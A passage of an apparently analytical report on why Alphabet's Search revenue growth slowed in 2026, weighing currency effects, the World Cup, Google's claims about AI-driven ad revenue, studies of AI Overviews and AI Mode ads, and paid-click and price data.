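The currency and timing explanations largely describe the same effect. A strong dollar reduced Alphabet's revenue by $1,605 million in the first quarter of 2025, and a slightly weaker one added $543 million in the second. Without those effects, Search would have grown about 12% and then about 11%, as in the table above, so the comparison would not have become harder. The second quarter of 2025 looked stronger mainly because the dollar had fallen, and the constant-currency calculation already adjusts for that.

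Sparks's measure held up so well because the large yearly swings in currency's effect nearly cancelled out over two years. Over two years, currency added 1.4 points to Alphabet's growth as of the first quarter of 2026 and 1.7 points as of the second. By looking back two years, Sparks removed most of the currency effect without estimating it.

Comparisons that were hard for reasons other than currency can explain little of the second-quarter slowdown, because they started later. Ashkenazi warned about them in July, but for the third quarter, when the year-earlier growth rate would rise from 12% to 15%. Search growth fell to 12% in that quarter's results, which Alphabet published in October, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026).

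### The World Cup

The first 20 days of the football World Cup fell in the second quarter, and the United States was one of the hosts, so currency and timing alone may not explain the slowdown. Ashkenazi said the tournament had mainly helped YouTube, but gave no amount. It may also account for part of the extra American revenue.

Any revenue the World Cup added to Search raised second-quarter growth by about 0.18 percentage points for every $100 million. If Search has the company's average exposure to currency, $90 million of added revenue would account for all of the small acceleration estimated above, and anything more would mean that the underlying business had slowed. If currency effects fall entirely on advertising, that threshold rises to about $650 million.

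Pichai said that use of Search reached an all-time high during the tournament, but this gives little idea of how much the tournament affected revenue. Searches for scores and kick-off times probably carry few ads. He also did not say whether the record came before or after the quarter ended on 30 June.

YouTube's ad revenue is a very rough guide to the size of the World Cup's effect. Adjusted for currency in the same two ways, its growth rose by 4.5 to 5.4 points between the two quarters, or about $440 million to $530 million, though some of that may have had other causes. If, for illustration, the World Cup added about half as much to Search revenue, $250 million, then without it constant-currency growth in Search would have changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points from the first quarter to the second. A small real slowdown is therefore possible. A slowdown of two points or more would require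 a much larger World Cup effect, or Search earning a far smaller share of its revenue abroad than Alphabet as a whole.

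## Google's view that AI increases search advertising revenue

If exchange rates caused the slowdown, Search revenue was still growing by about 16% a year excluding their effect, and Google's executives credited AI for much of that growth. Across several earnings calls, they argued that AI answers lead people to search more and ask longer questions, which reveal more about what they want. By their account, Google's Gemini models use the extra detail to show ads on searches that used to have none, and advertisers then make more sales at an acceptable cost and spend more.

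Every step in Google's argument is plausible, and Google has published numbers for most of them. But none of those numbers measures Search revenue, and several would be consistent with AI adding very little to it.

### More searches

In Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024), Pichai said that AI Overviews were increasing search usage and that the effect grew as people got used to them. In July 2025, Google said that AI Overviews were producing over 10% more queries worldwide "for the types of queries that show them", according to PPC Land's *Google AI Overviews drive 10% search growth as Alphabet reports $96.4B revenue* (2025).

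The 10% increase applied only to certain types of query, so its effect on total searches was smaller. If a fifth of all searches were of those types, 10% more of them would raise the total by only 2%. That would fit Reid's court testimony of the same year, which put the increase in American searches at 1.5% to 2%. AI Overviews are most common on informational searches, which seldom carry ads, so the gain in revenue was probably smaller still. Digiday also cautioned that the 10% figure did not mean AI Overviews accounted for 10% of all queries, and considered the effect on revenue unclear.

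In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai said that total queries and commercial queries had both been growing, and that this growth had sped up in the third quarter, largely because of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Search revenue growth rose from 12% to 15% in the same quarter. The claim about commercial queries is the most useful of Google's claims about queries, because commercial searches bring in nearly all the revenue, but he gave no figures. Schindler repeated it on Alphabet's first-quarter call in April 2026, but in July he and Pichai spoke only of growth in queries generally.

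The most prominent number in July was AI Mode's 1 billion monthly users. In October 2025 Alphabet had reported 75 million daily users. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the monthly count includes people who open AI Mode only once a month, and they add little to the daily count. Some of the new users may also not have sought out AI Mode, since by February 2026 users could go straight from an AI Overview into an AI Mode conversation, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026).

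Query counts can overstate or understate growth in the demand that advertisers care about. Alphabet said in February that a significant portion of AI Mode queries led to a follow-up question. Someone who used to search once for "flights to Lisbon" and click on an ad may now ask three questions before making the same booking. If Google counts each question as a query, the number of queries triples but the airline still sells one ticket. The count can also understate demand when one long question replaces several short searches.

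Pichai called the increase from AI Mode "incremental". To know this, Google would have to compare people who have AI Mode with similar people who don't, and it has not published such a comparison.

### What a longer question is worth

Google learns much more about what a person wants from a request for gluten-free pizza for nine children, delivered by six o'clock, than from a search for "pizza delivery". An ad from a pizzeria that can fill the order is more likely to get a click, and the click is more likely to become a sale, so the pizzeria can afford to bid more.

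An advertiser may not have to pay more for a more specific search, however, because in Google's auction it pays just enough to stay ahead of the next advertiser. If three pizzerias compete for "pizza delivery" but only one makes gluten-free pizza, that one has no competitor when someone searches for gluten-free pizza delivery, and it pays only the reserve price, the minimum Google accepts. Google may earn less from that search even though it is worth more to the advertiser. More detail about what people want therefore raises Google's revenue only if enough advertisers still compete for each search.

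Michael Nathanson of the research firm MoffettNathanson asked in October 2025 how the longer queries in AI Mode affected advertisers' returns, and Schindler replied that it was too early to go into the details. In February, he said that Gemini had increased Google's ability to show ads on longer searches that were "previously challenging to monetize". He said much the same in April and July, without giving the number of such searches or how much revenue they produced.

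### Ads on searches that used to have none

Showing ads on more queries could bring Google a lot of money. In April, JPMorgan's Doug Anmuth asked how much room Google had to go beyond the 20% of queries on which it had historically shown ads. Schindler said he saw "upside in that coverage number".

In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, ads appear on 200 and earn $60, or 30 cents per search with ads. If Gemini finds suitable ads for ten more searches, coverage rises from 20% to 21%, a change few users would notice. At 30 cents each, those searches would add $3, raising revenue 5%. Even at 15 cents each, they would raise it 2.5%, more than the extra 2% Search would have earned if growth had not slowed. Google has not said whether coverage has risen.

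For shopping ads, which show a product with its picture and price, Schindler reported "a 20% improvement in showing highly relevant ads", according to Alphabet's July transcript. He did not give the starting point, so the share of highly relevant ads could have risen from 10% to 12% or from 50% to 60%. Google also decides which ads count as highly relevant. A more relevant ad often replaces another ad, and Google then earns more only if more people click or the new advertiser pays more. Schindler had said in February that Gemini was meaningfully reducing the number of irrelevant ads, which is good for users but may leave some searches with no ads.

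AI Max is a setting that matches ads to queries beyond an advertiser's keywords. Schindler said it had unlocked "billions of net new queries" in the third quarter of 2025 alone. In July 2026, according to Alphabet, he described them as searches that "weren't really monetizable before".

"Net new" has at least two meanings here. In April, Schindler used it to mean new to one advertiser. He said that AI Max had increased search volume for Etsy, the online marketplace, by 10%, and that 15% of the extra queries were "net new to their business". Those queries may already have carried rivals' ads for years. If so, Etsy's arrival makes the auction more competitive, which is worth something to Google, but much less than an ad on a page that had none. Schindler's July wording suggests that he meant searches that had previously earned little or nothing. Billions of those would be real progress, but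 if they were spread over a year, they would still be a small share of Google's searches.

AI Max also does not increase the number of searches by itself. When Ross Sandler of Barclays asked in October 2025 whether AI Max was raising the share of commercial queries, Schindler replied that it lets advertisers reach a wider range of queries, and that whether people search more is a separate matter.

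### More sales for advertisers and more revenue for Google

By July, half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max. That number includes both large and small advertisers, so the share of spending is more informative. In April, Schindler said that more than 30% of customers' Search spending went through AI Max or Performance Max (PMax), an older type of campaign in which Google's AI decides where on Google's properties to place ads.

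According to Schindler, advertisers who adopt these campaigns get an average of 15% more conversions or value on Search "at a similar ROAS". A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a request for a quote. ROAS, or return on ad spend, is the value of the conversions divided by the cost of the ads.

When an advertiser's sales from ads rise and its return on ad spend (ROAS) stays the same, it must be spending more on ads, because ROAS is sales from ads divided by ad spending. A florist who spends $1,000 on ads and sells $5,000 worth of flowers through them has a ROAS of 5. If those sales rise 15%, to $5,750, and ROAS stays at 5, the florist must be spending $1,150, and the extra $150 goes to Google.

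In April, Schindler had instead said that these advertisers were getting more conversions "for the same spend". In that case the florist still pays $1,000, and Google gains nothing until the florist spends more. In his July example, AAA Auto Club Enterprises, which sells insurance, got 17% more conversions from AI Max while its cost per lead fell 11%. If every conversion was a lead, its spending rose by about 4% (1.17 × 0.89 ≈ 1.04), which falls between the two cases.

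The 15% may also overstate what AI does for an average advertiser, because advertisers mostly chose these campaigns themselves. Those who expected good results were probably more likely to try them, and those who got bad results were more likely to turn them off. A business that was already expanding would see conversions rise whichever setting it used. Google hasn't explained how it corrected for any of this, if it did. The figure also combines AI Max with PMax, so it can't show how well AI Max works on its own.

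Suppose the 15% is right anyway, and every extra dollar is new money for Google. If 30% of today's Search spending goes through these campaigns, without the gain they would bring in only about 26% of today's total (30 ÷ 1.15), and Search revenue would be roughly 4%, or about $2.5 billion a quarter, lower. That gain has built up since advertisers began using these campaigns, including the years when only PMax existed, so it would have added less than that to growth in any one year.

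Some of the extra spending would also replace revenue that Alphabet would have earned anyway. If the florist wins a click that another florist would have bought, Google gains only the difference in price. If the florist pays for the click by cutting a YouTube campaign, Search revenue rises without increasing Alphabet's total revenue.

PPC Land (2026) notes that Google measured the 15% itself, as it did the 14% gain in conversions that it advertised when AI Max entered open beta in May 2025. Independent tests published that November found that AI Max had a higher cost per conversion than the three older ways of matching ads to keywords in the same campaigns: exact match (searches with the same meaning as the keyword), phrase match (searches that include that meaning) and broad match (related searches). PPC Land does not say how large the difference was, and says that nobody has publicly resolved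 the conflict with Google's figures.

The two results may be compatible. For example, a campaign might get 100 sales at $10 each, for a total cost of $1,000, and AI Max might add 15 sales at $15 each, for another $225. AI Max then costs more per sale than the older match types, as the tests found, but the campaign's total sales rise 15% and its average cost per sale is $10.65, which is arguably similar. Extra sales usually cost more than the first ones because exact match has already reached the people who knew what they wanted. The tests also can't show what the campaign would have done without AI Max, because the match types reach different searches.

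In this example Google's revenue from the advertiser rises 22.5%, faster than the advertiser's sales. A high cost per conversion therefore benefits Google as long as advertisers tolerate it, which some may not. In a discussion under Mobile Dev Memo's *Alphabet Q2 2026 earnings* (2026), a reader described advertisers who complained that Google's ads had become worse value over the years. The newsletter's author replied that better targeting crowds some advertisers out of auctions, and that those with great results have little reason to join such discussions. The complaints therefore also come from a self-selected group.

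Google also uses AI to sell ads, and for this use it has given an amount. In October 2025, Schindler said that sales staff using Gemini had become over 10% more productive, which had led to "hundreds of millions in incremental revenue", though he didn't say over what period. Google's ad revenue was about $74 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The gain he described did not come from AI answers.

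### From "approximately the same rate" to "encouraged"

Google made its most direct claim about AI answers and revenue on 29 October 2024, when Schindler told analysts that for AI Overviews "we see monetization at approximately the same rate". Google had just started placing ads inside AI Overviews on phones in the United States. Until then, it had placed them only above and below.

In February 2025, Anmuth asked whether AI Overviews were still earning nearly as much as existing search, and Schindler repeated that the rate was approximately the same, according to Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*. On the next call, Anmuth asked what that meant for click-through rates and conversions. Schindler said this wasn't the moment to go into those details, AdExchanger's *Q1 Google's Earnings Are Up, AI Is Growing* reported. By that summer, AdExchanger's *Alphabet's Revenue Skyrockets And AI Overviews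 Gobble More Of The Search Pie* called his answer about the rate "mantra-like". In October 2025, he said the rate was approximately the same "even at our current baseline of ads".

He did not repeat the phrase in February or April 2026. In July he said that Google continued "to be encouraged with monetization performance" on queries with AI Overviews, even after it extended the overviews to more commercial queries.

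Google never defined the rate or said what it was comparing it with. The most natural reading is that a search with an AI Overview earns about as much as a similar search without one. If so, AI Overviews add revenue only by increasing the number of searches. The claim meant little while AI Overviews appeared mainly on informational queries, because a search that already earned almost nothing could easily earn the same with an AI Overview. It matters much more for commercial queries, but Google had stopped using the more precise wording by the time it told investors that AI Overviews had spread to more of them.

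"Approximately" also leaves a lot of room. Suppose that searches with AI Overviews would otherwise bring in 40% of Search revenue, and that AI Overviews reduce what they earn by 5%. Schindler could fairly have called that approximately the same rate, yet Search would lose 2% of its revenue, about as much as the slowdown cost it in the second quarter. (The 40% and the 5% are invented.)

The change of wording does not show whether the rate rose or fell. Google may have dropped the phrase because the rate had fallen, because it had risen, or because AI Overviews and AI Mode had become hard to separate. Still, "encouraged" is a weaker claim, since a company can be encouraged by a rate that is below the old one but better than it feared.

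### Ads inside AI Mode

Google made no such claim for AI Mode. In July, Schindler said only that performance across AI Overviews, AI Mode and the rest of Search together was "robust". Ads in AI Mode were still new. Schindler had described them as tests in October 2025 and as "early stages" of experimentation in February 2026. On the July call he discussed three formats:

| Format | What the user sees | Stage by July 2026 |
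|---|---|---|
| Text ads with contextual links | An ordinary text ad, plus links to pages on the advertiser's site that fit the conversation | In use, with the added links as a recent improvement |
| Direct Offers | An exclusive offer from a business, for a user who seems ready to buy | A pilot since January with brands such as Chewy and Gap; offers from IHG Hotels & Resorts due "soon" |
| Highlighted Answers | A marked sponsored link inside a list in the AI's answer | Introduced on 20 May; "early user traction" |

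Of the three ad formats, probably only the text ads had much reach. SE Ranking found them on about 29% of the commercial queries it sampled in AI Mode. Highlighted Answers existed for only the last six weeks of the second quarter, and Direct Offers had few named partners, so neither is likely to have affected Search growth noticeably by then.

Ads in AI Mode may matter more later. A user who asks for the best running shoes for flat feet and gets a list of five may well click on a sixth, sponsored pair. Executives cited formats, partners and traction but no revenue, so PPC Land went too far in concluding that advertising in AI Mode had become "a revenue input executives now cite to investors".

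### Revenue growth as evidence

Google's best evidence against these doubts is that Search revenue growth rose from 10% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% a year later. Over the same period, Google opened AI Mode to the public, launched AI Max and expanded AI Overviews to more than two billion users. Faster growth would be surprising if AI answers were destroying the advertising business.

Outside analysts found Google's view persuasive. When Search revenue growth reached 17% at the end of 2025, Mobile Dev Memo's *Alphabet Q4 2025 earnings* cited this as support for its author's favourable view of Google's AI strategy. Morningstar wrote in July 2026 that investors should pay attention to the "real returns" on Alphabet's AI spending, which it said included advertising growth.

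However, the rise from 10% to 19% exaggerates the improvement. Exchange rates lowered growth by about two percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and raised it by about three a year later. The first quarter of 2025 was also one day shorter than the same quarter of 2024, a leap year, which lowered growth by roughly another point. Without these effects, growth would have risen from about 13% to about 16%. Search revenue had also grown 13% in the last quarter of 2024, when AI Overviews had already reached more than 100 countries.

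That leaves a rise in Search growth from about 11% in the second quarter of 2025 to 16% in the fourth. The timing fits Google's argument, because AI Mode opened to all American users in May and AI Max became available worldwide in September. YouTube's ad growth fell from 15% to 9% between the third and fourth quarters. Ashkenazi attributed that mainly to the comparison with late 2024, when the American election had raised ad spending, but it still suggests that Search benefited from something YouTube lacked, rather than from a general boom in advertising.

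Growth then stayed at about 16% while AI Mode and AI Max kept spreading. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's view, because a feature that permanently raises revenue by 4% adds four points to year-over-year growth for only four quarters. After that, the year-earlier quarter includes the gain too, and growth drops back unless Google has found another gain. Ashkenazi's July warning about the third quarter followed the same logic.

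Because Google makes hundreds of changes to Search and its ads every quarter, the timing cannot show which change was responsible. Google made more than 20 changes to its automated bidding alone in the year to April 2026. Schindler said in both February and April that the strength of Search was "not due to a single driver".

Google's argument combines two uses of AI that could have opposite effects on revenue. Gemini chooses ads, and it also writes answers that may make ads less necessary. If better ad matching added six percentage points to Search revenue growth and AI answers subtracted two, AI would add four points overall. Google could then truthfully say that AI was increasing revenue, even though the answers were reducing it.

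Google could separate the effect of AI answers from that of changes to its ad system by withholding AI answers from a random group of users for several months, leaving the ad system unchanged, and comparing revenue per user. Revenue per query would be the wrong measure, because additional queries that earn little can lower the average even when total revenue rises. Google has not published results from such a test.

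## The view that AI answers reduce advertising revenue

Some analysts doubted Google's plans for AI answers before most users had seen one. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein downgraded Alphabet's shares and warned that putting generative AI into search results could create a "near-term air pocket on search ad pricing". Alphabet's accounts for 2025 show no such drop, with cost per click up 7%. Doubts persisted in July 2025, when AdExchanger wrote that investors had trouble believing Schindler's claim that AI Overviews earned about as much as ordinary results.

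Skepticism grew in the autumn of 2026, after Google said that AI Mode earned less per query than ordinary search. Duane Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argued that use of AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told The New York Times that Google was trying to turn "the best business in the world for 10 years" into one without the same advantages. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, reported that remark and complaints from ad buyers.

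AI could reduce Google's advertising revenue in three ways, which skeptics often conflate. A user may get what they need from the AI answer and not click on an ad, which lowers the number of clicks per ad. A user may search in AI Mode, which shows fewer ads per search than an ordinary results page. Or a user may ask ChatGPT instead of searching Google, which lowers the number of searches. Because each claim is about a different quantity, each needs its own evidence.

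### Answers that satisfy the user

Landymore argues that a person who finds the answer in an AI Overview has no need to scroll down through the links, where the ads are. This leaves out the ads that Google places above and inside AI Overviews, though users can ignore those too.

AI answers threaten ads more on queries where the person is comparing options, which search marketers call "commercial", than on "transactional" queries, where the person is ready to buy. An AI Overview can tell someone which kind of mattress suits a bad back, and may spare them visits to three mattress shops that would each have paid for the click. Someone ready to buy a mattress still needs to find a seller.

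Google has been adding AI Overviews to those queries. In *AI Overviews are expanding across commercial intent search*, Yudina and Skopec (2026) tracked more than 600,000 keywords on American desktop computers from November 2025 to April 2026. The share of commercial results pages with an AI Overview rose 71%, and in finance it more than tripled, but the share of transactional pages with one fell 5%. Ads and AI Overviews appeared together about twice as often as a year earlier. Semrush, which published the study, sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers and benefits when marketers worry about AI answers.

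The 71% rise probably started from a low base, however. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) found AI Overviews on 36% of informational queries, but on only 8% of commercial and 5% of transactional ones. A 71% rise from 8% would bring the commercial share to about 14%.

Seer, a marketing agency, also measured the click-through rate on ads, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. It tracked 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026, covering 297 million ad impressions.

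| Ad click-through rate | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with an AI Overview | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Queries without one | 26.0% | 21.8% |

In February 2026, people clicked on ads about a quarter less often when the query had an AI Overview. The AI Overviews may not be the cause, because Google shows them mostly on informational queries, where people would probably click on fewer ads anyway. The gap had also halved since January 2025, but that trend is hard to interpret because Seer labeled queries by whether they had an AI Overview in its latest snapshot and applied that label to every earlier month. Some queries in the first row may have had no AI Overview in January 2025, when their ads were already getting fewer clicks.

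An earlier Seer study found that ad click-through on informational queries with AI Overviews fell from 19.7% to 6.34% between June 2024 and September 2025, PPC Land reported. That study covered 3,119 queries from 42 organizations, with 1.1 million ad impressions. The later study had about 270 times as many impressions, included other kinds of query, and put the rate at 13% to 16% throughout 2025. Seer concluded that whatever AI Overviews were doing to unpaid results, "it is not doing the same thing to paid ads". The decline in the earlier study therefore probably doesn't describe search ads in general. Seer sells search marketing, and neither study used a random sample of advertisers.

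Click-through rates also leave out searches that show no ads. If an AI Overview pushed an ad off the page, Google would lose revenue, but the click-through rate might not change.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Hiding AI Overviews from randomly chosen users avoids the selection problem in Seer's data. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this from outside Google. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on desktop computers and had them install an extension that could change Google's pages. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google's pages unchanged, and the extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode. The first two groups made 70,132 searches over two weeks, and Google would normally show an AI Overview for about 42% of them.

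| Average clicks per search | Control group | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that trigger an AI Overview: unpaid links | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Queries that trigger an AI Overview: ads | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Other queries: unpaid links | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other queries: ads | 0.05 | 0.06 |

People clicked on ads about equally often whether or not they saw the AI Overview. They clicked on ads less than half as often on queries that trigger an overview as on other queries, even when the extension had hidden the overview. A simple comparison of pages with and without AI Overviews would therefore show a large gap in ad clicks that the overviews hadn't caused.

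The result is less reassuring for Google than it sounds, because ad clicks are rare. At 0.02 per search, the roughly 29,400 searches that triggered an AI Overview produced about 600 ad clicks. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they would need more data to detect small effects. Because of rounding, a difference reported as 0.00 could be almost 0.005, a quarter of the 0.02 rate. These queries produced a little over a fifth of all ad clicks in the control group, so losing a quarter of those clicks would reduce the total by 5% or 6%, compared with the slowdown of about two points that people were trying to explain in July.

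The researchers also did not include phones or measure what advertisers paid. Two weeks is too short for advertisers to change their bids in response to what users do.

The experiment neither confirms nor rules out the 10% increase in usage that Google (2025) reported for the types of queries that show AI Overviews. Those types made up 42% of searches, so Google's figure would mean a rise of only about 4% in total searches. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in that total. Users who saw no AI Overviews made about five fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, with a standard error of 8.6.

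### Unpaid clicks and Google's revenue

AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links. The fall was 38% in the April draft of one study and 39.8% in the June revision, according to PPC Land. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults, also found fewer clicks on pages with AI Overviews. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to those pages.

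These figures are bad for websites, but Google earns nothing from unpaid clicks, so it does not necessarily lose revenue when they disappear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google's ad revenue kept growing while publishers lost traffic. In the browsing data, people were more likely to end their session after a page with an AI Overview. This could matter more to Google, because people who leave make no further searches that might carry ads. The browsing study was observational, though, and people with simple questions may be more likely both to get an AI Overview and to stop after one search.

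Google may even gain from the loss of unpaid clicks. Aleyda Solis, a search consultant, used Similarweb data to examine whether ads had taken clicks from unpaid results. Her summary, reprinted by Briefly, shows the unpaid share of clicks falling from 73% to 50% for searches about headphones and from 73% to 56% for jeans. Text ads, rather than AI, gained most consistently. These figures are shares of clicks, so ads could be getting a larger part of a smaller total.

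### Fewer ads in AI Mode

The claim that AI answers reduce advertising revenue is easier to support for AI Mode, because outsiders can count its ads. SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking software, tested 50,032 keywords on 30 June 2026 and found text ads in AI Mode on 29.45% of commercial queries, Search Engine Land reported. Of the queries with ads, 71.1% had two and the rest had one, so AI Mode averaged about half an ad per commercial query (0.2945 × 1.711 ≈ 0.50). An ordinary results page can show four text ads above the results alone, although most pages show fewer. Search Engine Land gives no matching count for ordinary pages, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

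AI Mode showed ads on 24% of keywords with a cost per click below $2, 32% of those between $2 and $10, and 54% of those at $10 or more. Because ads appeared more often where clicks cost more, the revenue gap may be smaller than the gap in the number of ads. The share of keywords with ads varied even more by industry, from under 3% for healthcare to 72% for pets.

An ad's position also matters. In November 2025, early ads in AI Mode appeared at the bottom of the answer, according to Engadget's *Google is testing ads in AI Mode*. A user who had read that far might already have found what they needed.

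In mid-2026, AI Mode still showed ads only in the United States, according to *Google AI Mode ads*, a page by Adthena, which sells software to search advertisers. So if someone in London compared car insurance in AI Mode instead of on the ordinary results page, Google earned nothing from the search. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries around the end of October 2026.

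Google can also put more ads in each answer. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes one answer for shoppers with four sponsored placements. One answer isn't enough to tell how common this is, but the low number of ads in AI Mode is at least partly Google's choice and may not last.

But more ads may not bring more paid clicks. Google plans "conversational discovery ads" that appear inside AI answers and may include a chat agent, so that the user never visits the advertiser's website. *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out* (2026), a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson that ran in Newsday, describes the change as uncomfortable for both Google and advertisers. If a customer can ask a hotel's agent about prices without leaving the answer, Google may have to charge for the conversation or the booking instead of the click. Google was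 still testing the format when Search Engine Journal described it.

### Dilution and displacement

Fewer ads in AI Mode reduce Google's revenue only if people would otherwise have made the same searches on a page that earned more. In the invented example below, Google starts with 100 queries that earn $1 each. A year later, ordinary queries earn $1.10 each, and another 20 queries in AI Mode earn 20 cents each.

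| | A year earlier | All 20 AI Mode queries incremental | 10 of the 20 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| AI Mode queries | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All queries | 100 | 125 | 115 |
| Revenue | $100.00 | $119.50 | $108.50 |
| Revenue per query | $1.00 | $0.96 | $0.94 |

Queries rise in both cases, and revenue per query falls by a similar amount in each. But revenue grows 19.5% when all the AI Mode queries are incremental and only 8.5% when half are displaced.

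Without AI Mode, Google would have had 105 ordinary queries and earned $115.50. If all 20 AI Mode queries are additional, they add $4, and average revenue per query falls only because they earn less than ordinary queries. If ten of them replace ordinary queries, Google loses 90 cents on each of those, or $9, and gains only $2 from the other ten. Google then earns $7 less than it would have without AI Mode, even though its total revenue has grown.

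In this example, AI Mode reduces revenue if more than 18% of its queries displace ordinary searches, which is fewer than four of the 20 queries. This break-even share is the revenue from an AI Mode query divided by what a displaced query would have earned on an ordinary page (0.20 ÷ 1.10). In October, Schindler said that the majority of AI Mode queries were incremental, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). At the prices in this example, a simple majority would not be enough, because about 82% of queries would have to be incremental for AI Mode to break even.

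The real break-even share could be much higher, because most Google searches carry no ads. Google would lose almost no revenue if people mostly switched to AI Mode for questions about history homework, but even a small number switching to compare mortgages could cost it a lot. Estimating the real share requires knowing what the displaced queries used to earn, which Google doesn't publish.

In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, many of the users sent to AI Mode dropped out or found ways around it, and those who stayed rated their searches lower than the other groups did. People who dislike AI Mode are unlikely to move all their searches there by choice, which would limit displacement. But we can infer little from this about people who choose AI Mode, and the paper gives no figures for ad clicks there.

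Displacement could also grow quickly, because AI Mode queries were more than doubling every quarter. As a hypothetical example, if displacement reduced Search growth by half a percentage point in the first quarter of 2026 and that effect doubled each quarter along with the queries, it would reduce growth by one point in the second quarter and two in the third. The constant-currency estimates are too rough to rule out an extra loss of half a point between the first and second quarters. The skeptics could therefore be right about AI Mode even if exchange rates explain nearly all of the slowdown reported in July.

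### Commercial questions that go to ChatGPT

A person who asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy may never search for them on Google. Click-through rates and experiments on Google's pages can't measure that loss, because they cover only searches that people make on Google. Total searches could rise despite the loss if people were asking Google more questions of other kinds.

Some academic evidence suggests that this happens. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research showing that people who adopt chatbots make fewer web searches. That finding concerns web searches in general, including those that earn Google almost nothing, such as the searches a student replaces by asking ChatGPT for help with an essay.

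The figures on shopping come from companies with a commercial interest. BrightEdge, which makes search marketing software, found that visits to online shops from AI engines rose 752% in the year to November 2025, according to MediaPost's *Google Begins Displaying Ads In 'AI Mode'*. The figure includes visits from Google's own AI, which Google has not lost to a competitor. It is also hard to interpret without the starting number, because a shop that went from 10 such visits a month to 85 would show about the same increase.

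ChatGPT has also begun to compete for advertisers' money. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* found ads from 3,697 advertisers in 77% of the responses it tracked in mid-2026. Seer tracks responses for its clients, so its sample probably has far more product questions than ordinary use. The agency also corrected an earlier reading from 7.1% to 38%, which suggests the measurement was still unsettled. The share of responses with ads rose by 34 percentage points in two weeks around June, so ads in ChatGPT probably arrived too late to explain much of the second-quarter slowdown.

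Some advertisers have cut their spending on Google for other reasons. Marshall Evans, a marketer who works with small businesses, said he had cut one client's spending on search ads from $2,000 a month to $500 over a year, and complained that AI took up so much of the results page. Landymore reported that Evans had moved the money to Reddit and to streaming services such as Tubi, not to an AI assistant.

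Google probably lost less than $1,500 a month from that decision, because when one advertiser leaves an auction, the next bidder can take its place, usually at a lower price. The loss becomes serious if many advertisers leave the same auctions, because those who remain have less competition. One client's budget can't show whether that is happening, but 17% growth in Search revenue makes it unlikely that many large advertisers had made similar cuts by July.

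### Fewer clicks that are worth more

Even if AI answers reduce ad clicks, Google's revenue would not necessarily fall. Suppose a mattress shop gets 100 clicks at $2 each, and five of them lead to a sale. The shop spends $200 on advertising, or $40 per sale. If an AI Overview then answers the questions of 20 people who would have clicked without buying, the shop gets 80 clicks and the same five sales. It could pay $2.50 per click and still spend $40 per sale, and Google would still earn $200.

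Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* argues more broadly that AI shortens the path from a question to a decision, so advertising revenue has "moved upstream" to an earlier stage of the purchase. It cites Alphabet's first-quarter growth as evidence that Search is not dying. Digiday's *The winners and losers of Google’s AI Mode* suggested in 2025 that longer queries in AI Mode could make ads more relevant and increase click-through rates, which would partly make up for having fewer ads.

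The mattress shop won't automatically pay the extra 50 cents, though. The auction price rises only if rival shops also get more sales per click and raise their bids. If they don't, the shop keeps the savings and Google's revenue falls to $160. Some of the 20 people who no longer click might have bought a mattress later, in which case the shop has lost sales too.

Semrush's data show that AI Overviews often appear on keywords where clicks are expensive. In jobs and education, keywords with an AI Overview had an average cost per click of $5.02, compared with $1.51 for keywords without one. In finance the averages were $4.84 and $2.14. In six other industries, including games, sports, and food and drink, keywords with an AI Overview had the lower average. The higher prices could mean that AI Overviews make clicks more valuable in some industries, or that Google shows them on keywords that were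 already expensive. Yudina and Skopec compared different keywords, so they would need prices for the same keywords before and after Google added an AI Overview to tell which explanation is right.

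## What paid clicks and click prices show

Alphabet publishes one breakdown of Search revenue growth, into changes in the number of paid clicks and in their average price. This breakdown helps separate the three views, because a weaker euro lowers the dollar price of a click without reducing the number of clicks, while the number can fall when searches move to pages with fewer ads.

Alphabet reports changes in paid clicks and cost per click in Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the second quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 13% from a year earlier and cost per click rose 3% (Alphabet, 2026). In the first quarter, they had risen 13% and 5% (Alphabet, 2026). Price growth slowed while click growth did not, which fits the currency explanation. In the third quarter, click growth slowed to 8% and price growth rose to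 4%. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) took these figures from the October filing because Alphabet had left them out of its earnings release.

### Seven quarters of clicks and prices

Click growth and price growth multiply to give revenue growth, so each pair of figures can be checked against the revenue Alphabet reported.

| Quarter | Paid clicks | Cost per click | The two combined | Search revenue |
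|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | +2% | +7% | +9.1% | +9.8% |
| Q2 2025 | +3% to 5% (estimate) | +7% to 9% (estimate) | | +11.7% |
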